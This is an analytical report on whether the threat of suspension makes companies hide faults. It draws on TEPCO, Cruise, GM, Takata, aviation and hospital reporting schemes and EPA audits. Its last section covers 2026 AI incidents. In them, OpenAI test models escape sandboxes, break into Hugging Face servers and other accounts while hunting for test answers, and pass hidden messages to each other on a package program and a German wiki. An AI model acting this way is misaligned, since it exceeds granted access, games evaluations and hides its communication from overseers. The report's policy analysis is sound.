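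Fear of a long outage was not the only motive. Tsunehisa Katsumata, who became TEPCO's president after the scandal, later said its engineers were so sure of their expertise that they saw no need to report problems they considered safe. The engineers may have been right about many of the cracks. In February 2003 the regulator concluded that the cracked shroud at Tohoku's Onagawa 1 reactor would pose no hazard for five years even if the cracks grew, according to The Japan Times' *Agency admits errors in reactor inspections* (2003). But the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center points out that the regulator's initial assurance about TEPCO's reactors relied on TEPCO's own calculations. It also cites a 1996 warning from the US nuclear regulator that a badly cracked shroud could interfere with emergency cooling and the control rods if a major pipe broke.

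One of TEPCO's frauds had nothing to do with the rule on cracks, so a more lenient rule would not have prevented it. At Fukushima I-1, staff pumped compressed air into the containment vessel, the structure that holds in radioactive material after an accident, so that it would pass a leak test. Any sensible standard would have required that test. The staff probably still cheated to restart the reactor on time.

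The government ordered that reactor to stay shut for 12 months as punishment for deceiving the regulator. *Tepco reactor faces one-year suspension*, a news report, says the order was TEPCO's first administrative punishment in the affair, and that officials thought the faked test worse than the hidden cracks because government inspectors had been present. Meanwhile TEPCO shut its other reactors for inspection, and by mid-April 2003 all 17 were off. Its chairman, its president and three other senior figures had resigned. Fukushima and Niigata prefectures had also withdrawn their consent for TEPCO to use fuel containing plutonium, a central part of national energy policy. Any single honest report would have done the company far less harm, but the engineer who hid a crack in 1994 was probably weighing a delay that was certain against a small chance of being caught.

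Japan reduced the risk to companies of reporting a harmless crack and increased the risk of hiding one. New rules took effect on 1 October 2003, and *Implementation of Regulatory Rules on Fitness-for-Service for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* explains that they apply an engineering society's codes to decide whether cracked shrouds and certain other parts are fit for use. The reform also made companies keep records of their voluntary inspections and raised the penalties for breaking the rules. However, under the version proposed in 2002, companies did not have to send those records to the regulator, so it still had to look for what they left out.

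### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise, mostly owned by General Motors (GM), had a great deal to lose in the autumn of 2023. In August the California Public Utilities Commission had allowed it to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour, and it wanted to expand. On the night of 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then failed to detect that she was underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

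The most detailed account of what followed is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the commission. An engineer told colleagues about the second movement at 3:45 the next morning, and over 100 employees knew of it before Cruise briefed any regulator. According to notes from a preparatory meeting, the company's deputy general counsel called the movement the "biggest issue candidly". Cruise nevertheless decided to play a video of the crash and wait for questions.

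At the meeting with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, the video froze and the presenter never restarted it after a pause. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company sent NHTSA the full video less than three hours later, but its written report that afternoon left out the dragging, and so did a second report a week later. A paralegal who did not yet know about the dragging had drafted the first report, but the deputy general counsel, who did know, was among those responsible for approving it.

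California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, says the video it saw on 3 October ended when the taxi first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present said they had played the whole recording, but one agreed with the DMV, and a search of the presenter's computer did not show who was right. According to second-hand accounts that the law firm collected, a Cruise employee said after the meeting that they had "dodged a bullet". The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency.

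Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and a fixation on correcting news reports that the taxi was at fault in the original collision. This explanation has some support, because Cruise showed the full video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials the same afternoon and answered their questions about the second movement. A company planning to hide the dragging would have been unlikely to show it to people who could tell the DMV.

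But Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and GM, and the firm did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) also noted in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report did not cover GM's internal discussions. In a November 2024 agreement, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. That wording covers anything from steering an inquiry to blocking it, and a company may admit a charge to avoid a trial. Still, the admission makes it hard to maintain that the omission from Cruise's written report was an innocent mistake.

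Neither document establishes that Cruise kept quiet because it feared a suspension, but the circumstances make it plausible. The DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices on 3 October to discuss a larger fleet, and early that afternoon the chief executive and chief operating officer rejected a suggestion that they ground the taxis until engineers had a fix. However, the internal messages from the night of the crash are mostly about the press. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege" from headlines, and Cruise kept telling reporters that the taxi had stopped immediately, even after its managers knew otherwise. Fear of bad publicity is hard to separate from fear of losing a permit, because Cruise's expansion depended on public officials.

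### How much of Cruise's punishment was for its silence?

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It gave two reasons: the cars could not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging, which kept the DMV from judging how safe its cars were. The suspension was corrective in form, since Cruise could get its permits back by fixing the problems. Of the eight things the DMV asked for, five concerned the crash and the safety of the cars, two concerned the missing information, and one was a copy of whatever Cruise had given NHTSA.

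It is unclear from the order whether the DMV would have suspended the permits over the crash alone. Some evidence suggests it might have chosen a milder measure. In August 2023, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet, and Cruise agreed. The DMV received the full video of the October crash on October 13 but declared the cars an immediate danger only 11 days later, after officials had accused Cruise at a meeting of misleading them. However, the October crash was much worse than the one in August, and the DMV may have needed the 11 days to examine the evidence. Most likely, the crash would have led to some restriction in any case, and Cruise's silence made it a full suspension.

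The payments are easier to divide:

| Consequence | Due to the collision | Due to missing or false information |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the pedestrian | $8 million | None |
| Recall of 950 vehicles for new software | All of it | None |
| Suspension of driverless permits | First ground | Second ground |
| State utilities commission's penalty | None | $112,500 |
| NHTSA's civil penalty | None | $1.5 million |
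| Federal criminal fine | None | $500,000 |

Cruise's settlement with the California Public Utilities Commission was $112,500, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024). This was the highest penalty the commission could impose, according to Carrier Management (2024), at $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information. In its *Consent Order*, NHTSA penalized Cruise for the two incomplete crash reports, even though the agency already had the video when it received the first. The order also required Cruise to report regularly on its operations for at least two years.

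The three penalties for withholding information add up to about $2.1 million. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* puts Cruise's operating losses since 2016 at more than $10 billion, an average of over $3 million a day. The penalties were therefore smaller than an average day's loss, and any serious punishment for the concealment came from the suspension.

The suspension had severe effects. Cruise stopped driverless service in every market, lost most of its senior leaders and cut 24 percent of its staff. In December 2024, General Motors (GM) stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed and growing competition (*GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles*, 2024). With less than $500 million in revenue against its losses, the business might have closed anyway. The suspension delayed Cruise's growth and helped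 its competitors, but it would be wrong to treat Cruise's end as entirely the result of an incomplete briefing.

### When a shutdown was not the main fear

GM stayed silent about a deadly defect for years, even though it had little reason to fear a shutdown. The ignition switch in several of its small cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM engineers knew from the early 2000s that the switch was weak, and drivers complained of stalling. In 2005 the company rejected a better part that would have added about a dollar to the cost of each car. It did not begin the recall until February 2014. GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

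Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that knowledge of the defect was scattered across the company. Engineers had classified the stalling as an inconvenience to customers rather than a safety problem, so nobody treated it as urgent. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, so later investigators could not understand why newer cars had fewer failures until an expert working for a dead driver's family took old and new switches apart and compared them. Committees discussed the problem for years, but no one took responsibility for it.

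This account does not excuse GM's last two years of silence. According to the facts GM later accepted, some of its staff knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could stop airbags from working. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges* reports that GM admitted failing to tell its customers and regulator about the defect, and agreed to forfeit $900 million. GM's compensation fund paid out nearly $600 million more. But the affected models had all gone out of production by 2012, so an order to stop making them would have cost GM nothing. A recall would have brought repair bills, lawsuits and embarrassment, which were reasons to delay whether or not a regulator could halt production.

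In 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud for giving the car makers that bought its airbags false test data about inflators, the devices that fill an airbag with gas. Executives knew that the data were false. The fraud had begun by about 2000, before the public knew of any defect, and was meant to win and keep contracts. Some of the inflators later exploded and sprayed drivers with metal, killing more than 30 people worldwide. The defect came to light through the injuries, recalls that Honda began in 2008, and former employees who spoke to journalists.

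An honest report in 2000 would have cost Takata some sales. Ten years later, it would have triggered a recall larger than the company could pay for. From then on Takata, like the start-up in the earlier example, would have lost everything by reporting the fault, so a threat of suspension could not have made its position much worse. Takata reached a $1 billion settlement with prosecutors, mostly compensation for car makers, and filed for bankruptcy in 2017. Fear of ruin may have prolonged the concealment, but it cannot explain why Takata started falsifying its tests.

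### The concealments that nobody has found

The TEPCO, Cruise, GM and Takata cases are known because somebody discovered what the companies had hidden. A company that hid a defect, repaired it quietly and hurt nobody would not be among the known cases. Nor would a company that reported a defect because it feared a worse punishment for hiding it, since its report would look routine and it would have no reason to explain its motive.

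The number of known scandals is a poor measure of whether a suspension power encourages concealment. Suppose 100 firms each find a serious fault. At first 80 report it and 20 hide it, and the authority discovers one in ten of the hidden faults, which produces two scandals. The authority then hires inspectors and threatens to suspend firms that conceal faults. Now 90 firms report and ten conceal, but the inspectors discover half of the hidden faults, which produces five scandals. Someone who counted only the scandals would think concealment had more than doubled, although it had halved.

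The opposite mistake, overlooking a rise in concealment, is just as easy to make. If the authority threatened to suspend every firm with a fault but hired no inspectors, 60 firms might hide their faults. If the authority discovered one in 30 of them, the public would again hear of two scandals, although three times as many firms were lying as at the start.

The threat of punishment may also make firms report more fully, as Cruise's later conduct suggests. After the suspension, its chief legal officer told colleagues that the most important thing was "to be complete and accurate" with regulators, and on 3 November the company finally described the dragging in a written report to NHTSA. Under its later settlement with the agency, Cruise also reviewed its older crash reports and added details to four of them. The threat of further punishment probably contributed to these disclosures. Had Cruise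 written an equally complete report on 3 October, nobody would have commissioned an investigation into its reporting, and the case would be missing from the evidence.

The known cases also overrepresent secrets that outsiders knew about or that led to injuries. TEPCO's contractor knew about the cracks, Cruise's taxi hit a woman on a public street, and the faults at GM and Takata killed people whose families could sue. Secrets that few people share and that injure nobody stay hidden longer. The evidence about motive is biased too, because much of it comes from lawyers the companies hired or settlements they negotiated, and a company would usually rather admit to confusion than to a calculated lie. Prosecutors have to prove that the company deceived someone, but they seldom need to prove which punishment it feared.

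An authority can correct part of this bias by making every company search its records, including companies that nobody suspects. Japan's nuclear regulator did this in late 2006. The following March, Hokuriku Electric admitted that control rods had slipped out of place at its Shika 1 reactor during an inspection in 1999 and started an accidental chain reaction. It had hidden the event for nearly eight years, even through the TEPCO scandal. Nobody had been hurt, and few people outside the plant could have known. A dangerous failure in an AI company's internal tests would be just as easy to hide if only a few engineers had seen it.

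## Does fear of punishment suppress incident reports?

Pilots, air traffic controllers and hospital staff tend to report more of their own mistakes when they can't lose a licence or a job for doing so. US factories disclosed more environmental violations after regulators took action against them, and also where the law protected those who disclosed. Fear of being caught therefore encourages reporting, even though fear of being punished for a report discourages it. But most of the research counts reports, and very little of it shows that accidents became rarer.

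### Immunity for near collisions

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, can suspend or revoke a pilot's licence. Losing a licence affects a professional pilot roughly as a model's suspension affects a company with one product. Pilots would not admit their mistakes because the FAA had this power, according to General Aviation News (2012). Some airlines tried anonymous schemes for reporting near misses, but these failed because pilots still feared federal discipline, according to an official chronology in Brown's *FAA History Lesson* (2008).

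In January 1968 the FAA offered immunity for reported near midair collisions. Its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) explains that many incidents had gone unreported because people feared enforcement, and that the reports the agency did receive often lacked useful detail. If anyone reported a near collision, the FAA would take no action against any person involved, even if the report or a later investigation revealed a violation. It would also keep names from the public if the reporter asked in writing. The FAA planned the study for one year but eventually extended the policy to December 1971 (*Near Midair Collision Reporting*, 1969). Its 1972 *Near Midair Collision Reporting* withdrew the immunity but promised that the agency would respond to reports with correction rather than discipline.

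The FAA's final report on the study counted 2,230 near collisions in 1968 and classed 1,128 of them as hazardous. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, gives 758 reports from pilots and crew for 1985, long after the immunity had ended. The two figures are hard to compare because by 1985 pilots could report to another agency instead, and the FAA had changed how it recorded reports. The circulars that began and ended the immunity give no yearly counts, so they do not show how much reporting rose in 1968 or fell in 1972.

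Actual collisions did not jump when the immunity ended. *Civil Aviation Midair Collisions Analysis* counts 25 in 1972, compared with an average of about 34 a year from 1964 to 1971. This is weak evidence either way, because the number varies a lot by chance and any benefit from the reports would have come slowly, through new procedures that outlasted the immunity.

### Why NASA receives the reports

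The permanent American reporting scheme grew out of a crash that a wider warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived. According to NASA's *ASRS*, that crew told their company, which warned its own pilots but had no way to pass the warning on to other airlines.

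In the spring of 1975, the FAA opened a general reporting programme and offered to waive discipline for people who reported an incident promptly and for others involved in it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, writes that the FAA ran the programme for about a year "without result". Most aviation organisations opposed it. They believed the agency had manipulated or left out data in its earlier study of near collisions, so they had little faith in its new promises.

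The FAA then asked NASA, which does research on aviation but cannot punish pilots, to take over. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976 with much the same waiver and received 1,464 reports in its first three months.

This is about as close as the aviation record comes to an experiment on who should receive reports. People distrusted a promise of immunity when the body that punishes them would also hold their names, and many accepted it when another body held the names. But other things changed too. The FAA persuaded the main organisations of pilots, controllers and aircraft owners to recommend the scheme to their members, after agreeing to keep the names of airlines and the makes of aircraft out of the data.

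NASA's procedure is designed to keep the reporter's name from the FAA. A lawyer or pilot first checks each report for crimes and accidents. NASA leaves the names on these reports and sends those about crimes to the Justice Department and those about accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. An analyst reads all the other reports and may telephone the reporter with questions. The analyst then removes whatever could identify the reporter and returns a strip from the form to them as proof of filing.

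Two kinds of immunity protect the reporter, which Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* calls use immunity and transactional immunity. Use immunity stops the FAA from using the report, or anything derived from it, to punish someone. Transactional immunity protects the reporter from punishment for the incident itself, even if the FAA learned about it from radar or a witness. Neither covers accidents or crimes. Under the original waiver, the FAA could also punish reckless flying, gross negligence and wilful misconduct if it had evidence from another source.

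### The dispute of 1979

In 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, tried to abolish transactional immunity. He told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, but the immunity had prevented another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond added that the FAA's regional directors had learned nothing significant from the reports.

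Congressman John Burton found that the immunity was not to blame for all of the blocked cases. In about 28 percent of them, the FAA had missed the 45-day deadline for asking NASA about a report. In another 40 percent, he found deficiencies in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. NASA's alert bulletins also produced some practical results in 1979, including a new surface for a runway that was dangerously slick in the rain.

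The managers of the scheme examined about 3,300 of the FAA's enquiries from 1978 and found matching reports for only 175. They took this to mean that few violators were using the scheme to escape punishment. But nobody had reported about 95 percent of the incidents that the FAA asked about, although a report would have protected everyone involved. Some of those people may not have noticed their mistake or may never have heard of the scheme. Still, removing the punishment evidently did not lead people to report most of the errors that the FAA already knew about.

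The two sides compromised, and a narrower waiver took effect in July 1979. It protects only the person who reports, not everyone involved. The FAA can still investigate and record a violation, but it imposes no fine or licence suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must also have sent NASA a report within ten days, and the FAA must not have found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years. Dyer writes in *Aviation Safety and Reporting System ASRS in Jeopardy* that a person can use the immunity only once in five years.

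The president of the airline pilots' union had predicted that no pilot or controller would give details of an incident if Bond succeeded. Reporting grew after the compromise, and *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) gives a figure of 32,000 reports a year. The last row of the table is an average calculated from the running totals that Reynard and NASA published.

| Period | Who received reports | Who escaped punishment | Reports |
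|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 to early 1976 | FAA | Reporter and others involved | Too few to be useful |
| April 1976 to early 1979 | NASA | Reporter and others involved | 16,000 in under three years |
| 1997 | NASA | Reporter only | About 32,000 a year |
| 1995 to 2002 | NASA | Reporter only | About 37,000 a year |

The table is evidence against the claim that reporting collapses without complete immunity for everyone. It does not show that the narrower waiver worked better, because air traffic also grew over these years and more people heard of the scheme. Reynard, who directed the scheme, thought a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity but considered use immunity essential.

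Fear of punishment may even have increased the number of reports. Pilots have the strongest reason to file when they suspect that a controller saw their mistake, because the report can protect their licence. The airline that handed out blank forms understood this. An authority that never punished anyone could not offer immunity in return for a report.

In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory for aviation staff and protected those who reported in time from punishment, except in accidents and cases of sabotage or substance abuse. According to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003), controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after. However, most of the new reports concerned minor events that nobody had previously recorded. Reports of aircraft that came too close together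 rose from about 15 to between 40 and 49. This rough tripling is therefore a fairer measure of how much the law reduced underreporting, though some of the increase may reflect the new duty to report rather than the protection.

### Hospitals

Denmark then applied the same idea to medicine. Under its Patient Safety Act, in force since January 2004, hospital staff must report adverse events, such as a wrong dose or an operation on the wrong side of the body. Their employer, the health authorities and the courts may not discipline them because of the report. This protection resembles use immunity, since it doesn't cover what the authorities learn in other ways, such as from a patient's complaint. The hospital's owner analyses the event and passes an anonymous version to a national database.

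The Danish database received fewer than 6,000 reports in its first year and more than 100,000 a year a decade later. The protection was in place from the start, so most of that growth cannot be credited to it. Denmark extended the reporting duty to family doctors, pharmacies and nursing homes in 2010, and let patients and relatives report from 2011. The Act also introduced the duty and the protection together, so the Danish figures cannot be used to separate their effects.

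Research on hospital staff finds that fear of blame is one of several reasons they don't report incidents. Justin Waring interviewed 28 specialist doctors in Britain for *Beyond Blame* (2005). Fear of blame discouraged them from reporting, but many also thought that errors were inevitable and forms pointless, and some did not want managers to use the data to supervise them. Sue Evans and colleagues surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in six Australian hospitals for *Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting* (2006). The most common deterrent was never hearing what came of a report; about 58 percent of the doctors and 62 percent of the nurses agreed that it put them off.

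These studies asked people to explain their own behaviour, and people may find it easier to complain about paperwork than to admit fear. But there is also evidence that staff often do not recognise events as reportable. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared hospitals' incident reports with a review of Medicare patients' records. The hospitals' systems had captured about 14 percent of the events that harmed patients. Staff had not thought that most of the missing events were reportable. A clearer definition of what to report might help with this problem, which immunity does not address.

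### Why better teams may record more errors

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, tested whether well-run hospital teams made fewer mistakes with drugs. For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she surveyed the staff of eight nursing units in two American hospitals about their leadership and working relationships, while other researchers collected six months of data on drug errors. Contrary to her expectation, units with better leadership and relationships had higher error rates. The highest rate was about ten times the lowest.

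Edmondson suspected that the better units recorded more errors because their staff were more willing to talk about mistakes, not because they made more of them. She sent an assistant, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, to observe the units and interview their staff. The assistant ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the recorded error rates. In the units with few recorded errors, nurses described managers who blamed people and made them feel like children on trial.

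The sample of eight units was very small, and nobody knew how many errors each unit had actually made. A busy unit with sicker patients might have both more errors and more experience of discussing them, so the study doesn't prove that open teams are safer. But it does show why ranking hospitals by recorded errors can put them in the wrong order. An authority that suspended whichever developer reported the most incidents could make the same mistake.

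The nurses in Edmondson's study were mostly afraid of their own manager, not of a regulator, and a statute can't easily remove that fear. In a company, too, news of a fault has to get past several managers before anyone can decide whether to tell the authority, and news of GM's faulty ignition switch did not get that far.

### When enforcement brings more disclosure

The strongest evidence that enforcement can increase reporting comes from American environmental law. Since 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, as revised in 2000, a company must disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it and normally correct it within 60. The EPA waives the entire punitive part of the fine if the company found the violation through a systematic audit, and 75 percent of it otherwise.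 The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious harm, and violations that an inspector was about to find.

*Coerced Confessions* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2008) compares facilities that used this policy with others that could have. Facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if they had recently been the target of enforcement measures such as inspections, and also if the law gave them immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Kaplow and Shavell's reporting condition implies both effects.

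Regulators choose to inspect plants where they expect violations, and a plant with more violations also has more to disclose. An inspection may also teach managers what the rules require, so that they recognise violations they had overlooked. Statistical controls can reduce these problems but can't remove them. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that enforcement mainly makes plants hide violations, because recently inspected plants should then have disclosed less.

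*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and they more often concerned missing paperwork and less often emissions. Companies may be disclosing problems that are cheap to fix while hiding expensive ones, or audits may simply be better at finding missing forms than leaks. In either case, an authority that judged its policy by the number of disclosures would overrate it.

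In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to police themselves improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators also inspected them less, which the improvement seems to have justified. But these facilities had volunteered, and their managers may already have decided to clean up. The same researchers' *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) found that companies were more likely to keep such commitments when they were under heavy surveillance, and when they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. Companies with poor records were the least likely to follow through.

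### Rewards for a clean record

Some employers pay a bonus or hold a prize draw when a team goes months without an injury. If a worker reports an injury, the team loses the reward, which gives workers a reason not to report. There is little direct evidence that these schemes discourage reporting, though many safety specialists believe they do. In 2012 Congress's auditors found only two statistical studies that had tested the effect on reporting, and neither detected one. Four other studies credited such schemes with reducing injuries but hadn't checked whether workers had merely stopped reporting them.

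Hester Lipscomb and colleagues (2013) surveyed 1,020 apprentice carpenters for *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*. Reporting was 50 percent less common where employers disciplined workers for getting injured. Rewards for low injury counts had little measurable association with reporting. The survey relied on the apprentices' own accounts of their workplaces at a single point in time, but it suggests that punishment affects reporting more than the loss of a reward does.

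In a smaller study, *Under-Reporting of Work-Related Disorders in the Workplace* (1999), Glenn Pransky and colleagues surveyed 98 workers in industrial plants whose managers were aiming for no reported injuries. Fewer than 5 percent had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30 percent had lost time or gone on restricted duties because of one. Workers' reasons for not reporting included fear of reprisal and a belief that pain was a normal part of the job. The study had no comparison group without the target, so it can't show how much of the gap the target caused.

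The pressure in these plants came from managers who wanted good incident figures, and the threat of suspension could create the same pressure in an AI company. If a certain number of incidents triggered a suspension, managers would have a strong reason to reward teams for reporting few incidents, even if no one ordered engineers to keep quiet.

### More reports do not mean more safety, or less

After most US air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981 and lost their jobs, the FAA repeatedly cited a fall in reported near collisions as a sign that flying was still safe. Moore recounts how a consumer group obtained the original field reports from three of the agency's nine regions and found many near collisions that pilots had reported but that never reached the agency's database. The FAA then revised its count from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984. The number of reported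 near collisions had in fact been rising since the strike.

The corrected figures were not a good measure of danger either. A pilot could report a near miss at any distance, so the count mixed dangerous encounters with trivial ones. The FAA found no correlation between near-miss reports and collisions. In 1985, when it logged 777 near misses, there were 24 collisions, the second-lowest total in 20 years.

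Automatic detection gives a rough idea of how many incidents voluntary reports leave out. Bellamy (2013) reports that the number of recorded incidents in which aircraft flew too close together doubled in 2012, to 4,394. The FAA attributed the rise to a new system that records every such event, instead of relying on controllers and pilots to report them. If that is right, about half had gone unreported, even though the FAA already had a programme, separate from NASA's, that promised not to punish controllers for mistakes they reported. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)*, credits that programme with far more reports than controllers had filed before, so it had helped, but it had not made reporting complete.

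An authority also has to read the reports it receives. Claims Journal's *Federal Air Safety Program Falling Short* (2012) describes an inspector general's finding that the controllers' programme was collecting data without using them effectively to improve safety. The FAA already held data on many close calls near Washington's National Airport when an airliner and an army helicopter collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people. According to Insurance Journal's *Close Calls at National Airport Raised Questions. Why Were No Changes Made?* (2025), the transportation secretary said that anyone paying attention would have seen the problem.

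In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (2015), Ann-Marie Howell and colleagues similarly found no significant link between how many incidents English hospitals reported and how many of their patients died. This fits Edmondson's explanation, since a hospital may report often because it is careless or because it is honest, and these effects would tend to cancel out.

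Reports are still useful for the hazards they describe, such as a slick runway or a confusing chart, and one good report may prevent a crash that many routine ones would not.

### Why individuals and companies respond differently

A pilot who reports a mistake bears all the risk of punishment, while most of the benefit goes to other people. If nobody saw the mistake, the pilot gains nothing personally by reporting it. Removing the punishment removes the main obstacle, and the pilot's professional conscience may then be enough to prompt a report. A company has no such conscience, although its employees do. Its lawyers can compare the consequences of disclosing a problem with those of having it discovered, and it can order an audit when an inspection makes discovery seem more likely. This probably explains much of why enforcement increased disclosure among factories.

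Pilots would confess to NASA but not to the FAA, whereas many companies disclose violations directly to the EPA, which can fine them. The EPA has published exact terms for its discount on fines, and a company's lawyers can hold it to them, while pilots in 1975 had to trust an agency that they thought had already misused their data. A company may also care less about confidentiality if it expects inspectors to find the violation anyway.

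All of these schemes limit their protection for deliberate wrongdoing, so they provide little evidence on whether leniency would have led TEPCO's engineers to report records they had falsified themselves. Honest mistakes and deliberate wrongdoing are harder to separate in AI. A model's dangerous behaviour is usually unintended, but releasing the model despite a poor test result is a deliberate decision, and protection written for honest mistakes might not cover a developer who made it.

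| Evidence | Who reports, and to whom | What it implies for a company facing suspension |
|---|---|---|
| FAA's near-collision study, ASRS | Individuals, to the regulator and then to NASA | Indirect: shows how to get information from staff |
| Danish aviation and hospital laws | Individuals, to confidential systems | Indirect: protects staff, not their employer |
| Edmondson | Nurses, to their manager and researchers | Indirect: shows why a fault may never reach the board |
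| Short and Toffel | Companies, to the body that punishes | Direct, though for fines and prosecution rather than suspension |
| Pfaff and Sanchirico | Companies, to the body that punishes | Direct: leniency may bring in mostly minor faults |
| Carpenters and factory workers | Workers, to their employer | Indirect: warns against incident targets |

Even the environmental studies are an imperfect guide to the effects of suspension. An EPA discount reduces a known penalty, and the company can usually correct the violation while it keeps operating. An AI developer that reports a dangerous fault may lose its main product until it finds a repair, and waiving the punitive part of a fine would not prevent that loss. No study in the table measured how companies behave when disclosure could close the business.

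NASA's main protection, anonymity, would also be hard to extend to AI companies. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend that AI incidents be reported to an independent body, and an engineer could well use such a channel. But NASA can hide an airline among many others, while only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so a description of what a model did might be enough to identify its maker. Anonymity would also make repairs harder. NASA could warn every pilot about a confusing chart without saying who had misread it, but an authority that learned of a dangerous fault in an unnamed model would still have to find out which model to fix.

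## What have AI companies disclosed while facing possible suspension?

For much of 2026, the largest AI developers faced a real possibility of losing a main product over a fault. The June shutdown of Claude Fable 5 showed that a government could take a leading model offline within hours, and from August the European Commission could seek a recall. OpenAI and Anthropic continued to disclose incidents in which their models broke into other people's systems, which counts against the fear that a threat of suspension stops developers from disclosing incidents. But most of these incidents left traces that somebody else might have found, and outsiders found several of them first. Authorities in Florida and Brussels have also used the disclosures against the companies that made them.

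### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI measures how well its models can hack by asking them to break into test software. It switches off many of the usual safeguards so that the result shows the models' full ability. The models work in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that are supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 models escaped by exploiting flaws in the program that fetched software packages for them. They looked for the test answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran their own code on dozens of its servers.

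On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion into its systems by an autonomous AI agent, meaning a model that acts on its own over many steps. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was and had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff linked the alert to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

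OpenAI publicly admitted the breach two days after the alert, which is fast. Cruise took a month to describe its taxi's crash fully in writing. A week after that admission, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services during the attack, and into a few more during other tests. OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office of the breach.

But OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use the package program as a message board, where agents left notes for one another. In early July the agents' activity crashed the program. Security staff closed some of the holes, rebuilt the program and let the tests resume. OpenAI says that the leaders handling that problem did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. As in the General Motors ignition switch case, some employees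 had information that others needed.

Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's explanation that the May warning got lost and that nobody chose to ignore it. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how the models had behaved, but Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that their access covered only 26 June to 13 July. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem.

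### Incidents that outsiders found

Agents from OpenAI also spent about two months of 2026 passing messages to each other in roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. Outside researchers found the posts, and OpenAI confirmed its role on 5 September. Its leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

OpenAI said it had stayed silent about the episode because it classed it as misalignment, its term for a model acting in ways nobody intended. It had handled the Hugging Face incident as a security breach, for which companies have an established routine, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports. When a company sorts incidents this way, one can go undisclosed without anyone deciding to conceal it. General Motors similarly classed stalling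 in its cars as an inconvenience.

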